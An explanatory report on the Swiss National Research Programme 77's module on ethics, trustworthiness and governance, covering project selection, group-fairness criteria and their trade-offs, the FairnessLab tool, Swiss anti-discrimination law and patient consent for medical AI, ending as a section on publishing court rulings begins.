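# Ethics, trustworthiness and governance in the Swiss National Research Programme "Digital Transformation" (NRP 77)

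## The programme, its ethics module and how projects were chosen

National Research Programme 77, "Digital Transformation" (NRP 77), funded research on how digital technology is changing education, work and public life in Switzerland. It had a budget of 30 million Swiss francs, and its 46 projects ran between 2020 and 2025. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the country's public research funder, ran it on behalf of the Federal Council, Switzerland's national government. The programme had three modules. Module 1 dealt with education and learning, and Module 3 with the economy and the labour market. Module 2, "Ethics, trustworthiness and governance", dealt with digital systems that people rely on but cannot check for themselves. Its questions were whether predictive software treats people fairly, who is responsible for its mistakes, how private data stay private, and how online platforms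 affect democratic debate.

### A subject chosen by the government

The Swiss government chooses the subject of a National Research Programme, whereas in ordinary research funding scientists propose their own subjects and the funder picks among them. The State Secretariat for Education, Research and Innovation (SERI) collects and pre-selects ideas, and the Federal Council decides which to approve, according to the SNSF's *National Research Programmes (NRPs)*. These programmes have so far lasted three to five years and cost between 5 and 30 million francs, which puts NRP 77 at the top of the range.

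The SNSF's *Call document NRP 77 "Digital Transformation"*, its November 2018 invitation to researchers, lists the conditions that Swiss law sets on the choice of subject. A subject is generally suitable if Swiss research can contribute significantly to solving the problem, if the solution needs several disciplines, and if the research can be expected to have practical applications within five years. The government also considers whether it could base its own decisions on the results. The five-year condition applies to the subject before research begins, so it does not guarantee that any single project will have practical applications in that time.

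Digital technology can also change a lot in five years. The 2018 call's examples of novelty included blockchain, self-driving cars and spoken-language home assistants. The SNSF anticipated this problem and required applicants to explain how they would respond to fast-changing conditions and keep their results relevant after the research phase. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, more than two years after the first projects began.

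On 8 March 2018, SERI gave the SNSF the mandate to develop a concept for the programme. On 9 May the National Research Council, the SNSF body that decides on grants, elected a Steering Committee of nine academics led by Abraham Bernstein, a professor of informatics at the University of Zurich. Seven of the nine worked outside Switzerland, including the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, then at Bath, and the law professor Natali Helberger in Amsterdam. The committee wrote the concept, which the Federal Council approved on 21 September. The committee later assessed the proposals and picked the projects. It also issued the programme's conclusions in 2026, so they are not an outside evaluation.

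### The module's aim and its six clusters

The SNSF gave the module two aims. The first was to assess the ethics of digital change, including whether it is compatible with basic norms and fundamental rights in Switzerland. The second was to find out under what conditions people, firms and authorities can create digital infrastructure and services that deserve trust. The SNSF also wanted practical solutions for individuals, organisations and society.

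Six thematic clusters spelled this out. In plain words, they were:

1. What has to be in place, in law, technology, organisations and markets, for digital services to respect public values and human rights.
2. How digital change affects society, democracy, the economy, the state, the law and cultural identity, including the trade-off between liberty and security.
3. How to protect the rights of individuals, workers, groups and whole countries. The SNSF had terrorism and interference by states in mind, but also the way people's identities shift when they depend on digital infrastructure that crosses borders.
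4. How new media change the production and use of political information, whether they fragment society, what this does to trust in political institutions, and what the state should do about it.
5. Which other ways of generating trust might exist in a digital society.
6. How people make decisions that affect the security and trustworthiness of digital systems, and whether better education or better design would improve those decisions.

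The first three overlap so much that many projects would fit any of them. The sixth is narrow enough to study in a laboratory, where a researcher can reword a security warning and count how many people still click. The SNSF wrote that a programme of limited means and duration could not contribute to every issue on the list, and that some of the questions in this module can be only partly answered at national level.

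### Trust, trustworthiness, governance and accountability

The module's work uses four words throughout that people tend to confuse in everyday speech. Trust is the attitude of relying on a person, an institution or a system and expecting it to do what it should. Trustworthiness consists of the qualities of a system or institution that make trust deserved, such as accuracy, security and honest handling of data. Governance means the laws, informal norms, institutions and technical design choices that steer how people use a technology. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain and justify a decision and to bear the consequences if it was wrong.

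A system can be trusted without being trustworthy, as an invented case shows. Suppose a canton, one of Switzerland's 26 member states, uses software to sort applications for a housing benefit. It replies within a minute, in clear language, and nine out of ten applicants surveyed say they trust it. But it also turns down one valid application in eight, because the online form has room for only one employer and the software miscalculates the income of anyone with two jobs. Nobody has noticed, so applicants still trust the system despite its low trustworthiness. A publicity campaign that raised their trust further would do harm, since fewer people would appeal.

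The canton in this example has plenty of governance: a data protection law, an office habit of following the software's suggestion, and the form itself, which caused the error. It lacks accountability, because no named office has to give a rejected applicant reasons or make up the lost payments when the rejection was a mistake.

A form counts as governance here, following the SNSF's *Second call for proposals* of December 2019. The call lists formal regulation, informal norms and technological design as kinds of governance, and invites research on making all of them more transparent, explainable, fair and accountable. The housing case shows why design is included, since a field on a form can exclude people as effectively as a clause in a statute, but without parliamentary debate.

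The SNSF was less consistent about trust. In the summary of the 2018 call, it described the module's task as "ensuring and building trust in digital infrastructure and digital services", but in a later passage on practical benefits it wrote of "appropriate and informed levels of trust". The second wording is better, since the appropriate level of trust in a bad system is very low. *Digital Trust*, a briefing for politicians and officials by the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), makes a similar distinction. It lists three dimensions: the trust of users, the trustworthiness of providers and institutions, and technical security measures.

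By the end of the programme Bernstein had gone further, telling the interviewer Brigitte Blöchlinger in *We need a culture for addressing AI errors* (2026) that trust is "the wrong concept when it comes to machines". He prefers "appropriate reliance", which means depending on a system for a given task as far as facts and experience justify. His reason is that AI systems rest on statistical methods, which always have a margin of error. He therefore called for accountability, saying that people should be able to challenge a decision when the system errs and that it should be clear who is responsible for the error.

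### From 324 sketches to 46 projects

The budget set aside 9 million francs for each of the three modules and 3 million for administration, the synthesis and communication, though the Steering Committee could shift money between them. Applicants first submitted a pre-proposal of at most six pages. The committee itself decided which of these should go forward, sometimes with advice from reviewers. The groups it invited then wrote a research plan of up to 20 pages, which external experts reviewed. The committee then made recommendations, and the National Research Council made the final decision.

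The criteria included the usual ones of scientific quality and the applicants' track record. Proposals also had to be interdisciplinary, preferably joining computer science or engineering with the social and behavioural sciences, and the SNSF gave priority to projects of high practical relevance. These two criteria were more typical of a national programme. The SNSF expected an average project to cost between 300,000 and 600,000 francs and to last three to four years, with about one month a year for work with other NRP 77 teams.

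The SNSF reported in *NRP 77 "Digital Transformation" starts with 37 projects* that it had received 324 pre-proposals. The committee invited 90 groups to submit full proposals, and 89 did. It funded 37 projects, about one in nine of the original applicants, with a total of 21 million francs. Most applicants were rejected at the first stage, on the basis of six pages, while roughly two in five full proposals succeeded. The average grant was about 570,000 francs, near the top of the expected range.

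In December 2019 the committee found that the projects approved in the first round did not cover some topics in Modules 1 and 2, and the SNSF opened a second call worth 5.4 million francs. Of this, 3.6 million was for the ethics module, which was expected to fund five or six projects, and none was for Module 3.

The committee named two gaps in the ethics module. The first was journalism and the public sphere: how automation, personalisation and large platforms affect the media's role in democracy, how citizens inform themselves before elections and popular votes, and how to safeguard journalistic independence. The second was the legal framework, including whether digital services need new rules on who is responsible for what. Scholars may well have tried to fill these gaps in the first round, since the SNSF let rejected applicants revise and resubmit their proposals. The SNSF excluded the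 development of applications, platforms or infrastructure for the commercial sector.

These gaps were large. If the committee kept to its plan of 9 million francs for the module, two fifths of that was still unspent after the first round. The SNSF expected the second call to add about eight projects across both modules, and the final count of 46 is nine more than the original 37.

### The module's projects

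The table below is incomplete. It lists six projects, while 9 million francs would pay for about 16 at the average grant of the first round. All six belong to NRP 77, but they are placed in this module because of their subject matter, and no official list confirms this. Text in brackets is a description of the project rather than its title.

| Project | Leader | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| Socially acceptable AI and fairness trade-offs in predictive analytics | Christoph Heitz | Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) |
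| (Accountability in medicine) | Bernice Elger | University of Basel |
| Creating an ethical and legal governance framework for trustworthy cybersecurity in Switzerland | Markus Christen | University of Zurich |
| Open Justice vs. Privacy | Andreas Lienhard, Thomas Myrach, Matthias Stürmer | University of Bern; Bern University of Applied Sciences |
| Digital Democratic Innovations to Empower Citizens in the Digital Age | Marc Bühlmann | University of Bern |
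| (Participatory platforms and trust in politics) | Regula Hänggli | University of Fribourg |

A project's subject does not always show which module it belonged to. The University of Fribourg's *National Research Programme 77 at Unifr* (2020) mentions Edy Portmann's research on smart cities next to Hänggli's project. Portmann's research could belong here because it concerns public infrastructure, or equally to Module 3, which covered digital public administration.

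The demand for mixed teams shaped the make-up of projects. Heitz's fairness project had partners at the universities of Zurich and St. Gallen and a budget of 619,808 francs, according to ZHAW's *Socially acceptable AI and fairness trade-offs in predictive analytics*. According to the Research Center for Digital Sustainability's *NRP77 Open Justice vs. Privacy*, the project on court rulings brought together a centre for public management in Bern's law faculty, an institute of information systems and a group working on digital sustainability.

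Documents from projects like these differ greatly in their value as evidence. A research plan records what a team intended when it applied for funding. *Digital Democratic Innovations to Empower Citizens in the Digital Age* (Bühlmann, Gerber and Heidelberger, 2019) sets out a plan to recruit 1,250 citizens for a study of online deliberation before a popular vote. That figure is evidence only of the study's design, and only the team's later publications can show how many people took part and what resulted. The programme's policy conclusions are further removed from the data because a committee drew them from many projects.

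### The synthesis report

The Steering Committee presented those conclusions on 28 May 2026 in a synthesis report, the programme's closing document. Such a report interprets finished research for politicians, officials and the public, and is not binding on the government or parliament.

It is somewhat unclear how strongly the committee meant its advice. In the SNSF's English press release, *National Research Programme*, the report offers "policy considerations". The German version, which AlphaGalileo carried as *Nationales Forschungsprogramm*, refers to twelve "Impulse", roughly "prompts". Bernstein's page at the University of Zurich, *Societal Digitalization*, describes them as twelve "evidence-based recommendations" drawn from more than 300 publications. The milder words seem more apt because they leave the choice with the people accountable for it, while "recommendation" suggests that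 research has shown one course of action to be right.

The report's overall message is that Switzerland can use the opportunities of digital change and limit its risks only if politics, business and society work together. This is a judgement about how a country should proceed, and no single project could prove or refute it. The SNSF also claimed that digital solutions work only if their makers develop them together with the people affected, which is easier to test. Its example was AI in hospitals. Bernstein told Blöchlinger about a promising system in intensive care in Zurich and one in a Bern emergency department that brought no benefit. As he described them, neither case included the comparison needed to test the claim, between a tool built with the staff and one built without them.

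The SNSF had written that technology "alone" does not determine success. Swissinfo's *Switzerland must act on digitalisation, according to research report* went further, saying that the deciding factor is how people use AI, not the software itself. That claim fits poorly with the ethics module, which counted technical design among the forms of governance, and with the housing example, where the applicants with two jobs used the form correctly.

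## Fairness in decisions based on predictions

Employers, banks and insurers use software to predict things about people, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, and base decisions on these predictions. The module's project on whether such decisions treat groups fairly, "Socially acceptable AI and fairness trade-offs in predictive analytics", ran from June 2020 to December 2024 under SNSF grant 187473. Christoph Heitz of ZHAW led it with the philosopher Michele Loi and the management scholar Ulrich Leicht-Deobald. According to ZHAW, the project started from the premise that nobody understood well how statistical definitions of fairness relate to what people perceive as fair, or to what philosophers mean by justice. The team planned to connect the three in a "Fairness Lab", software that would show developers, companies and politicians how a decision system affects different groups.

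### A prediction and the decision made from it

Researchers in this field often speak of a "fair prediction". Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) reject the phrase in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*. They argue that a prediction affects people's lives only through a decision, and that one prediction can lead to many different decisions.

Their example is a bank deciding whether to lend. Let p be the probability that a customer repays, α the bank's profit if the customer does, β its loss if not, and γ what it would earn by using the money elsewhere. Lending is worthwhile if pα − (1 − p)β is greater than γ, which means that p must exceed (β + γ)/(α + β). As an invented example, suppose the bank earns 1,000 francs on a repaid loan, loses 9,000 on a default and has no other use for the money. It should then lend only to people whose chance of repaying is above 90%. If it raises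 its interest rate and earns 2,250 francs per repaid loan, the threshold falls to 80%. The model is the same, but everyone between 80% and 90% now gets a loan, and if one group has more people in that range, the gap between the groups also changes. Someone who tested only the model therefore could not tell whether the lending was fair.

The team therefore divides the responsibility. The decision-maker, such as a bank manager, has to choose which groups to compare, which fairness criterion to apply and how much profit to give up for it. The "prediction-modeler", often a data scientist in another department or company, has to deliver the model and tell the manager how accurate it is, how its scores translate into real probabilities in each group, and how those probabilities are spread within each group. Without this information, the manager cannot work out which cut-offs would satisfy the criterion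 with the least loss of profit.

The claim that a model as such cannot be the reason for unfairness seems slightly too strong. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes an American healthcare algorithm that used the cost of care as a proxy for illness and so selected too few Black patients for extra support. Moving the cut-off would not have addressed the cause, since the scores measured cost instead of illness. Under the team's scheme, the fault lies with the decision-maker, who specifies what the model should predict. That may be right about who is responsible, but the modeler is often better placed to notice the problem.

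### Three criteria and one hiring example

Group fairness is the requirement that some statistical property of decisions be equal across groups. Most versions of it belong to one of three families. Write A for a person's group, Y for the fact that the decision-maker would like to know (1 if the applicant is suitable, 0 if not) and D for the decision (1 if selected, 0 if rejected). For any two groups a and b:

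- Independence: P(D=1 | A=a) = P(D=1 | A=b). The employer selects the same share of each group.
- Separation: P(D=1 | Y=y, A=a) = P(D=1 | Y=y, A=b), for y = 0 and y = 1. Suitable people have the same chance of selection in both groups, and so do unsuitable people.
- Sufficiency: P(Y=1 | D=d, A=a) = P(Y=1 | D=d, A=b), for d = 0 and d = 1. Those selected are equally likely to be suitable whichever group they come from, and the same goes for those rejected.

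An employer can satisfy separation while violating independence and sufficiency, even though all three seem fair. Suppose there are two groups of 100 applicants, with 50 suitable people in the first and 20 in the second. Separation holds if the employer selects 80% of the suitable people (the true positive rate) and 20% of the unsuitable ones (the false positive rate) in both groups. The employer then selects 40 suitable and 10 unsuitable people from the first group, and 16 of each from the second. Independence fails because 50% of the first group and 32% of the second are selected. Sufficiency fails because 80% of those selected from the first group are suitable, but only 50% of those from the second.

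The employer could try to fix this by moving the bar for the second group. The figures for the lower and higher bars are invented, but as with a real predictor, reducing one kind of mistake increases the other.

| | Selected | Suitable people selected | Unsuitable people selected | Suitable among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 80% |
| Second group, same error rates | 32 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 50% |
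| Second group, lower bar | 50 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 36% |
| Second group, higher bar | 15 | 12 of 20 (60%) | 3 of 80 (4%) | 80% |

The lower bar achieves independence, but unsuitable people in the second group are now twice as likely to be selected as those in the first. The higher bar makes those selected equally likely to be suitable in both groups, which meets half of the sufficiency criterion, but four suitable people in the second group miss out on a job they would otherwise have got.

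The conflict arises because the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of suitable people. If a group's base rate is b, the employer selects a share FPR + b(TPR − FPR) of that group, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. When error rates are equal across groups, this share differs whenever b does, unless the predictor is no better than chance. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) sets out the best-known theorem of this kind, by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan. The theorem covers scores as well as yes-or-no decisions, and its only exceptions are perfect prediction and equal base rates.

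The theorem followed a public dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly labelled high-risk, which is a failure of separation. The company behind COMPAS replied, also correctly, that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, which is a version of sufficiency.

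Enforcing a criterion can also have strange results. Suppose the employer wants exactly 40% of those selected from each group to be suitable. Half the first group is suitable, so picking its most promising members will always give 50% or more. To reach 40%, the employer has to pick from the least promising members instead. Scantamburlo and colleagues cite a proof by Baumann, Heitz and the computer scientist Anikó Hannák that this is the most profitable way to meet such a target. Baumann concludes that some constraints meant to increase fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off.

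All three criteria also take the pool of applicants as given. *Fairness in online ad delivery* (2024), by Baumann, Hannák, Heitz and Piotr Sapiezynski, looks at an earlier stage, when platforms determine which users see an advertisement for a job or a flat. If a job advertisement reached only half of the suitable people in the second group, the employer's 80% true positive rate would mean selecting only 40% of all the suitable people in that group, and an audit of the applications would not detect the problem.

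### Which criterion applies when

The team responds to the conflict by arguing that the right criterion depends on what a decision does to people. In *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, Loi and Heitz (2022) argue for one criterion, between-group calibration. This is sufficiency applied to a score, so a score of 0.8, for example, should correspond to the same frequency of the outcome in each group.

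They first equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination, using a definition from the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen. Roughly, someone discriminates by treating a person worse because that person belongs to a socially significant group, where acts of that type either leave the group worse off or come from animosity or a belief that its members are inferior. It follows that a statistical gap matters when it makes a group worse off.

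In the next example, Ann and Bob get film recommendations with a score for how likely they are to enjoy each film. Watching a film they like is worth +1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0, so both should watch whenever the probability is above 50%. The scores are accurate for women but not for men. Bob doesn't know this, so he watches films he dislikes and misses films he would like, and men as a group end up worse off. Fairness here requires calibration, meaning that the scores must be accurate for men too. Equal error rates would not protect men, because every wrongly recommended film counts as one false positive, however unlikely Bob was to enjoy it. He loses 0.8 on average by watching a film he had a 10% chance of liking, but only 0.2 if the chance was 40%.

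Their other case is a judge deciding on parole. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each person kept in prison who would not have reoffended, and none otherwise. If the judge detains the same share of men and women who would not have reoffended, they argue, neither group is worse off, even though "high risk" and "low risk" then mean different things for the two sexes. Calibration is therefore not a requirement in this case, although it is in the previous one.

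Whether equal error rates are fair in the judge example depends on whether one counts all defendants or only those who would not reoffend. If 80 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men would not reoffend, and the judge wrongly detains 20% of them, then 16 women and 10 men are wrongly detained. The average female defendant is therefore worse off than the average male defendant. Loi and Heitz saw this and answered that the judge could equalise the total harm instead, again without calibration. Their main conclusion still holds, but the example no longer supports equal error rates. The example also leaves out the victims of people wrongly released. Loi and Heitz concede that other models of harm might lead to other fairness requirements.

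Insurance is closer to the film case because a score has to mean the same thing for everyone. In *Fairness and risk* (2023), Baumann and Loi defend sufficiency as the criterion for insurers, starting from the idea that members of an insurance pool should pay for the risk they bring to it. Independence would require equal premiums for groups with different expected claims. Separation would compare people by whether they later had an accident, which is largely luck. Sufficiency requires that people who pay the same premium have the same expected costs, whatever their group.

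A Swiss case makes sufficiency hard to accept without limits. In Swissinfo's *AI-driven discrimination*, Ursula Schneider Schüttel, president of the Federal Commission against Racism, said that some car insurers use AI-based models under which young men without a typically Swiss surname pay more. If these drivers cause higher costs than others with the same age, car and record, sufficiency requires the surcharge, because without it two people paying the same premium would bring different risks. Sufficiency does not determine whether a surname is an acceptable reason to charge someone more.

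#### Partial fairness

If the criteria cannot all hold exactly, perhaps they can all hold roughly. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, measure each shortfall by mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing tells you about another. Writing R for the prediction, the shortfall is I(R;A) for independence, I(R;A | Y) for separation and I(Y;A | R) for sufficiency, and zero means that the criterion holds. Their formulas imply a simple balance:

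I(R;A | Y) + I(Y;A) = I(R;A) + I(Y;A | R)

The term I(Y;A) measures the link between group and suitability that already exists in the world, so changing the predictor cannot alter it. In the hiring example, with the decision treated as the prediction, it is 0.073 bits. Separation holds, so the first term is zero and the terms on the right must sum to 0.073 bits, with 0.024 from the failure of independence and 0.049 from the failure of sufficiency.

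They then trained simple prediction models on three standard datasets: 1,000 German credit records, 6,167 COMPAS records and 30,162 American income records. Rewarding a model for independence also improved separation, and rewarding it for separation improved independence. Separation and sufficiency did not improve together, except that rewarding sufficiency seemed to help separation in the credit data. This fits the balance above, because eliminating the shortfalls in independence and separation leaves the whole 0.073 as a shortfall in sufficiency.

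Halving the number of bits does not obviously make a system half as unfair, and Hertweck and Räz leave open how to interpret a partial score. They also take seriously the scholar Ben Green's objection that small gains on such measures can distract from reforming an unjust system. For example, a bail algorithm may satisfy independence while the real injustice is cash bail.

More recent theory supports the move to approximate fairness but makes certification look harder. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a model as fair, because two groups can still differ in ways the list doesn't cover. Approximate fairness is still possible, but the more the groups' base rates differ, the more fairness one must give up to keep the same predictive power.

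#### Approximate justice

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, try to explain what all these criteria are for. Theories of distributive justice describe how benefits should be spread among individuals. Egalitarians want equal shares, sufficientarians want everyone to have enough, and maximin requires making the worst-off person as well off as possible. No real system achieves its ideal, so some people will get less than they should. If those people come mostly from one group, that is a further injustice, which on this account is what group fairness criteria detect. An auditor therefore has to check both how far the system is from the ideal and who gets less than they should.

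A decision can treat groups equally and still be unjust to individuals. A bank clerk who grants loans by tossing a coin shows no bias between groups but is unjust to people who would repay. The right way to compare groups also depends on the ideal of justice. Suppose everyone needs 10 units of food to survive. In one group, 95 people get 10.1 units and five get nothing, an average of 9.6. In another, 95 get 9.9 units and five get 20, an average of 10.4. By average, the second group looks better off, although 95 of its members starve. A sufficientarian, who holds that everyone should have enough, should instead compare the share of each group that has enough.

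Groups can be made to bear the shortfall equally by making the better-off group worse off and helping nobody, a drawback that philosophers call levelling down. Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell have proposed "levelling up" instead, which guarantees every group a minimum rate, for example of correct positive decisions. Hertweck and colleagues include this option in their scheme but don't choose between it and equality, saying that people can reasonably disagree. Their paper gives auditors a better list of questions, but not a criterion to apply.

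### From the planned Fairness Lab to the FairnessLab

The team did build its tool. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *FairnessLab*, describe a free, open-source web application that anyone can use to audit past decisions. The user uploads a dataset and answers six questions:

1. How much does the decision-maker gain or lose from each outcome?
2. How much do the people affected gain or lose?
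3. Which groups should the audit compare?
4. What entitles people to equal consideration (in lending, perhaps, the ability to repay)?
5. Should the goal be equality or another pattern, such as helping the worst-off most?
6. How much of the decision-maker's gain should fairness be allowed to cost?

The program then calculates a fairness score from the answers and plots it against the decision-maker's gain for many pairs of cut-offs. It marks the pairs where improving one value would worsen the other. According to the tool's website, *FairnessLab*, it handles only yes-or-no decisions, and users need good knowledge of the context but little technical knowledge.

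As a demonstration, the team audited COMPAS and found cut-offs that were both fairer and more efficient than the existing decisions. Under their assumptions, a fairer result would require favouring minority groups more than earlier audits had suggested. They added that no choice of cut-offs could make COMPAS fair, given the racism in the system around it.

The ZHAW team originally planned to test the method in existing human-resources cases and to assess the tool's usefulness with its intended users. The team collected feedback on the underlying framework at a workshop in Lausanne and from students in Zurich, but ZHAW's list of the project's publications includes no trial in a company. It is therefore still unclear whether the FairnessLab leads employers to make fairer decisions. A company could also easily misuse the tool by picking the answers that make it look good. Hertweck and colleagues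 hope that companies will publish their answers with reasons, so that others can challenge them, but the software does not require this.

The clearest practical results are in teaching. Ulrich Leicht-Deobald of Trinity College Dublin reports that ZHAW now uses project material in an undergraduate module on responsible AI and in continuing education, and that findings went into a report with recommendations for the Swiss parliament.

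### What people consider fair

Leicht-Deobald also ran four experiments on when people would accept a less accurate hiring algorithm in exchange for a smaller gap between women and men. The participants were managers, students and workers from Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to ZHAW's *Accuracy-Versus-Fairness Tradeoffs in Algorithm-Based Personnel Selection*, their choices depended on the severity of the unfairness, their own views about fairness and the algorithm's initial accuracy. It made no significant difference whether the experimenters defined fairness as independence or as equal chances for suitable candidates. In *AI in personnel selection*, Leicht-Deobald and Kandul (2022) registered the plan for one such experiment, with 240 participants, including a pilot of 40, and 60 in each condition. They planned to define fairness only as independence and to show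 half the participants a low-performing algorithm and half a high-performing one.

*Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) reports a later laboratory experiment that tested part of the thinking behind the FairnessLab. In March 2024, participants imagined an employment agency that uses software to give out places in a job-coaching programme. Coaching cost 10,000 dollars per person, a year of unemployment benefit 75,000, and a job paid 150,000. The software gave places to 88% of white and 67% of Black job seekers, with an accuracy of 77% and 72% respectively. Participants rated the fairness of this outcome and chose the measure they thought most suitable. Those who first received guidance on who benefits, by how much, and who deserves a place chose different measures from those who did not.

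Kandul and colleagues conclude that guidance helps lay people make more informed decisions, but their result shows only that guidance changes those decisions. One of the four measures participants could choose was derived from the guidance framework itself, so those who followed the framework had a reason to choose that one.

The paper also gives 78% for white and 69% for Black job seekers as the share of people able to benefit who received a place, but its other figures contradict this. It reports that 69% of all white and 46% of all Black job seekers both received a place and would find work. Combined with the accuracy figures, this puts the share at about 95% and 87%. The published 78% and 69% match the share of those coached who would find work, which is a measure of sufficiency. If participants saw the same figures, some of them chose between measures based on a wrong label. Even specialists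 can easily make this mistake, which is a reason to be careful about asking the public to choose.

### Discrimination law

Florent Thouvenin, Stephanie Volz, Soraya Weiner and Heitz made the project's legal contribution, a 2024 article on the technical foundations that lawyers need to apply and develop the law on discrimination by AI. Thouvenin, a law professor at the University of Zurich, later wrote a legal opinion with Nadja Braun Binder of the University of Basel for the federal commissions against racism and for women's issues. Braun Binder told Swissinfo that there is no legal vacuum in Switzerland but that "protection is fragmented".

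The constitution prohibits discrimination on grounds such as sex, origin and language. An algorithm can still discriminate through a proxy, a seemingly neutral fact such as a postcode that reveals a person's background. Deleting sex or origin from the data doesn't help much, as Scantamburlo and colleagues point out, because software can often infer them from what remains.

Braun Binder also argues that such discrimination is virtually impossible to identify case by case under current law, because the pattern appears only across many people. A rejected applicant from the second group in the hiring example knows only about her own rejection. To discover that the employer selected 50 people from one group and 32 from the other, she would need everyone's results, sorted by group. A court would then have to decide which gap counts as discrimination, since the same employer passes the test of separation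 and fails the other two.

Braun Binder and Thouvenin want politicians to work on a general anti-discrimination law for the public and private sectors. Interior Minister Elisabeth Baume-Schneider said their opinion compels the government to act. Switzerland has decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which covers the right to non-discrimination, and the government is working on a legal framework to close the gaps. The Federal Council and then parliament would have to approve any new law. The European Union, by contrast, adopted an AI law in 2024 that obliges providers of high-risk systems to be transparent and reduce discrimination and bias.

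## Accountability and law in medicine, courts and cybersecurity

People can contest a decision only if someone has to explain it to them. Three of the module's projects studied this kind of duty in settings where technology makes it hard to fulfil: hospitals that use AI, courts that publish rulings online, and organisations under cyberattack.

### Medical AI and the patient's consent

Bernice Elger, head of the Institute for Biomedical Ethics at the University of Basel, led EXPLaiN, a project on what doctors and patients have to understand about medical AI, from October 2020 to September 2024. According to the University of Basel's *Ethical and Legal issues of Mobile Health-Data*, the team chose two kinds of data that Swiss university hospitals already collect: readings from heart patients' smartwatches and records made around operations. Elger's partners included hospital doctors, computer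 scientists and Florent Thouvenin, the law professor who also worked on the fairness project.

The project's central concept was explainability, which means that the doctor understands why a system recommends what it does. Transparency is openness about the system, such as telling people that the hospital uses it, who made it and what data went into it. Accuracy is how often the system is right. Suppose a hospital publishes the complete code of a neural network that classifies 95 of 100 tumours correctly. The network is transparent and accurate, but it is not explainable if nobody can tell why it classified a particular tumour as malignant. A rule that sends everyone over 60 for a scan is explainable but inaccurate, because it misses every younger patient with a tumour.

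Doctors cannot always explain their own decisions either. *When and what patients need to know about AI in clinical care* (Shaw, Lorenzini and colleagues, 2025), the project's article in Swiss Medical Weekly, concedes this but argues that new technology may have to meet a higher standard to build and maintain trust. Accountability seems a better reason for a higher standard. A colleague or a court can question a doctor about a hunch, but a doctor who has merely passed on the output of an unexplainable system will soon be unable to answer.

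The article draws on interviews with doctors and AI experts, and on a legal analysis that Thouvenin, Elger and others published in January 2024. The interviews also led to two papers, on integrating ethics into AI development and on what the team called the "magical theory" of AI in medicine. Shaw and colleagues do not say how many people were interviewed. The University of Basel had also announced interviews with patients, but the article does not draw on any.

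#### Consent, information or neither

Shaw and colleagues start from the purpose of consent, which is to let patients make informed decisions about their own care. A patient who agrees to "AI" without knowing what it does has not made such a decision. Asking everyone about every program would therefore achieve little, and they call it disproportionate. What the doctor has to do depends instead on how the hospital uses the software:

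| Use of AI | What the doctor owes the patient | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The software advises and the doctor judges | Neither consent nor information, though the doctor may mention it | A program that checks for drug interactions |
| The software decides | Specific consent | An experimental system that sets the dose of anaesthetic by itself |
| The software replaces a person in conversation | Consent, so that the patient knows it is not a doctor | A chatbot that takes the medical history |
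| The hospital sends patient data to an outside AI company | Information and a chance to refuse, or explicit consent | Any AI service run outside the hospital |
| AI would give better care but the hospital does not use it | Perhaps information | Any case where evidence shows a benefit |

The second row has a legal basis. Many treatments would count as bodily injury if the patient had not consented, and patients who consent expect a doctor to make the decisions. If software makes them instead, that consent no longer covers the treatment. The fourth row follows from data protection law and would apply to any outside company, with or without AI. The article is inconsistent here, first describing a possible right to be told and to opt out, depending on local law, and later requiring explicit consent. These differ in practice because a patient who says nothing has neither opted out nor consented.

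One of the article's own cases, the prediction of atrial fibrillation, is a good test of the scheme. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. It may come and go, so a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, can look normal. Researchers have developed software that predicts the condition from a normal ECG. According to the article, a patient with such a prediction should take anticoagulants for life, but these drugs make dangerous bleeding more likely. As an invented example, suppose the software flags 100 people and 30 of them develop the condition. The other 70 would accept the risk of bleeding without any benefit, and the doctor could not tell them apart from the 30.

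Shaw and colleagues require explicit consent to the AI here because, they argue, the doctor has never seen an ECG showing the condition and cannot verify the prediction. The distinction between advising and deciding would not require consent, since the doctor still writes the prescription. Their requirement therefore rests on a different rule, which is probably better, because a doctor who cannot check the software's advice makes the decision only in name.

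The new rule needs a limit, however, because the need for explicit consent seems to depend both on whether the doctor can check the output and on how much harm an error would do. The article also lists software that predicts a drop in blood pressure during an operation up to ten minutes in advance. The anaesthetist cannot verify that prediction beforehand either, but Shaw and colleagues consider implicit consent sufficient. A false alarm in the operating theatre is over in ten minutes, while a false prediction of atrial fibrillation can mean decades of unnecessary medication.

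The heart patient would need to know that her ECG is normal, how often such predictions come true, and what she risks with and without the drug, but not how neural networks work. She might then prefer to wait for confirmation from a longer recording. If she takes the drug and suffers a bleed, her consent does not settle whether the doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer is responsible for a wrong prediction. The article covers disclosure but not liability.

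### Publishing court rulings without exposing the parties

People who go to court often have to reveal illnesses, debts or family quarrels. But courts have to publish their rulings so that the public can check how judges use their power. Andreas Lienhard, Thomas Myrach and Matthias Stürmer led "Open Justice vs. Privacy", a project on how courts can publish rulings without exposing the people involved.

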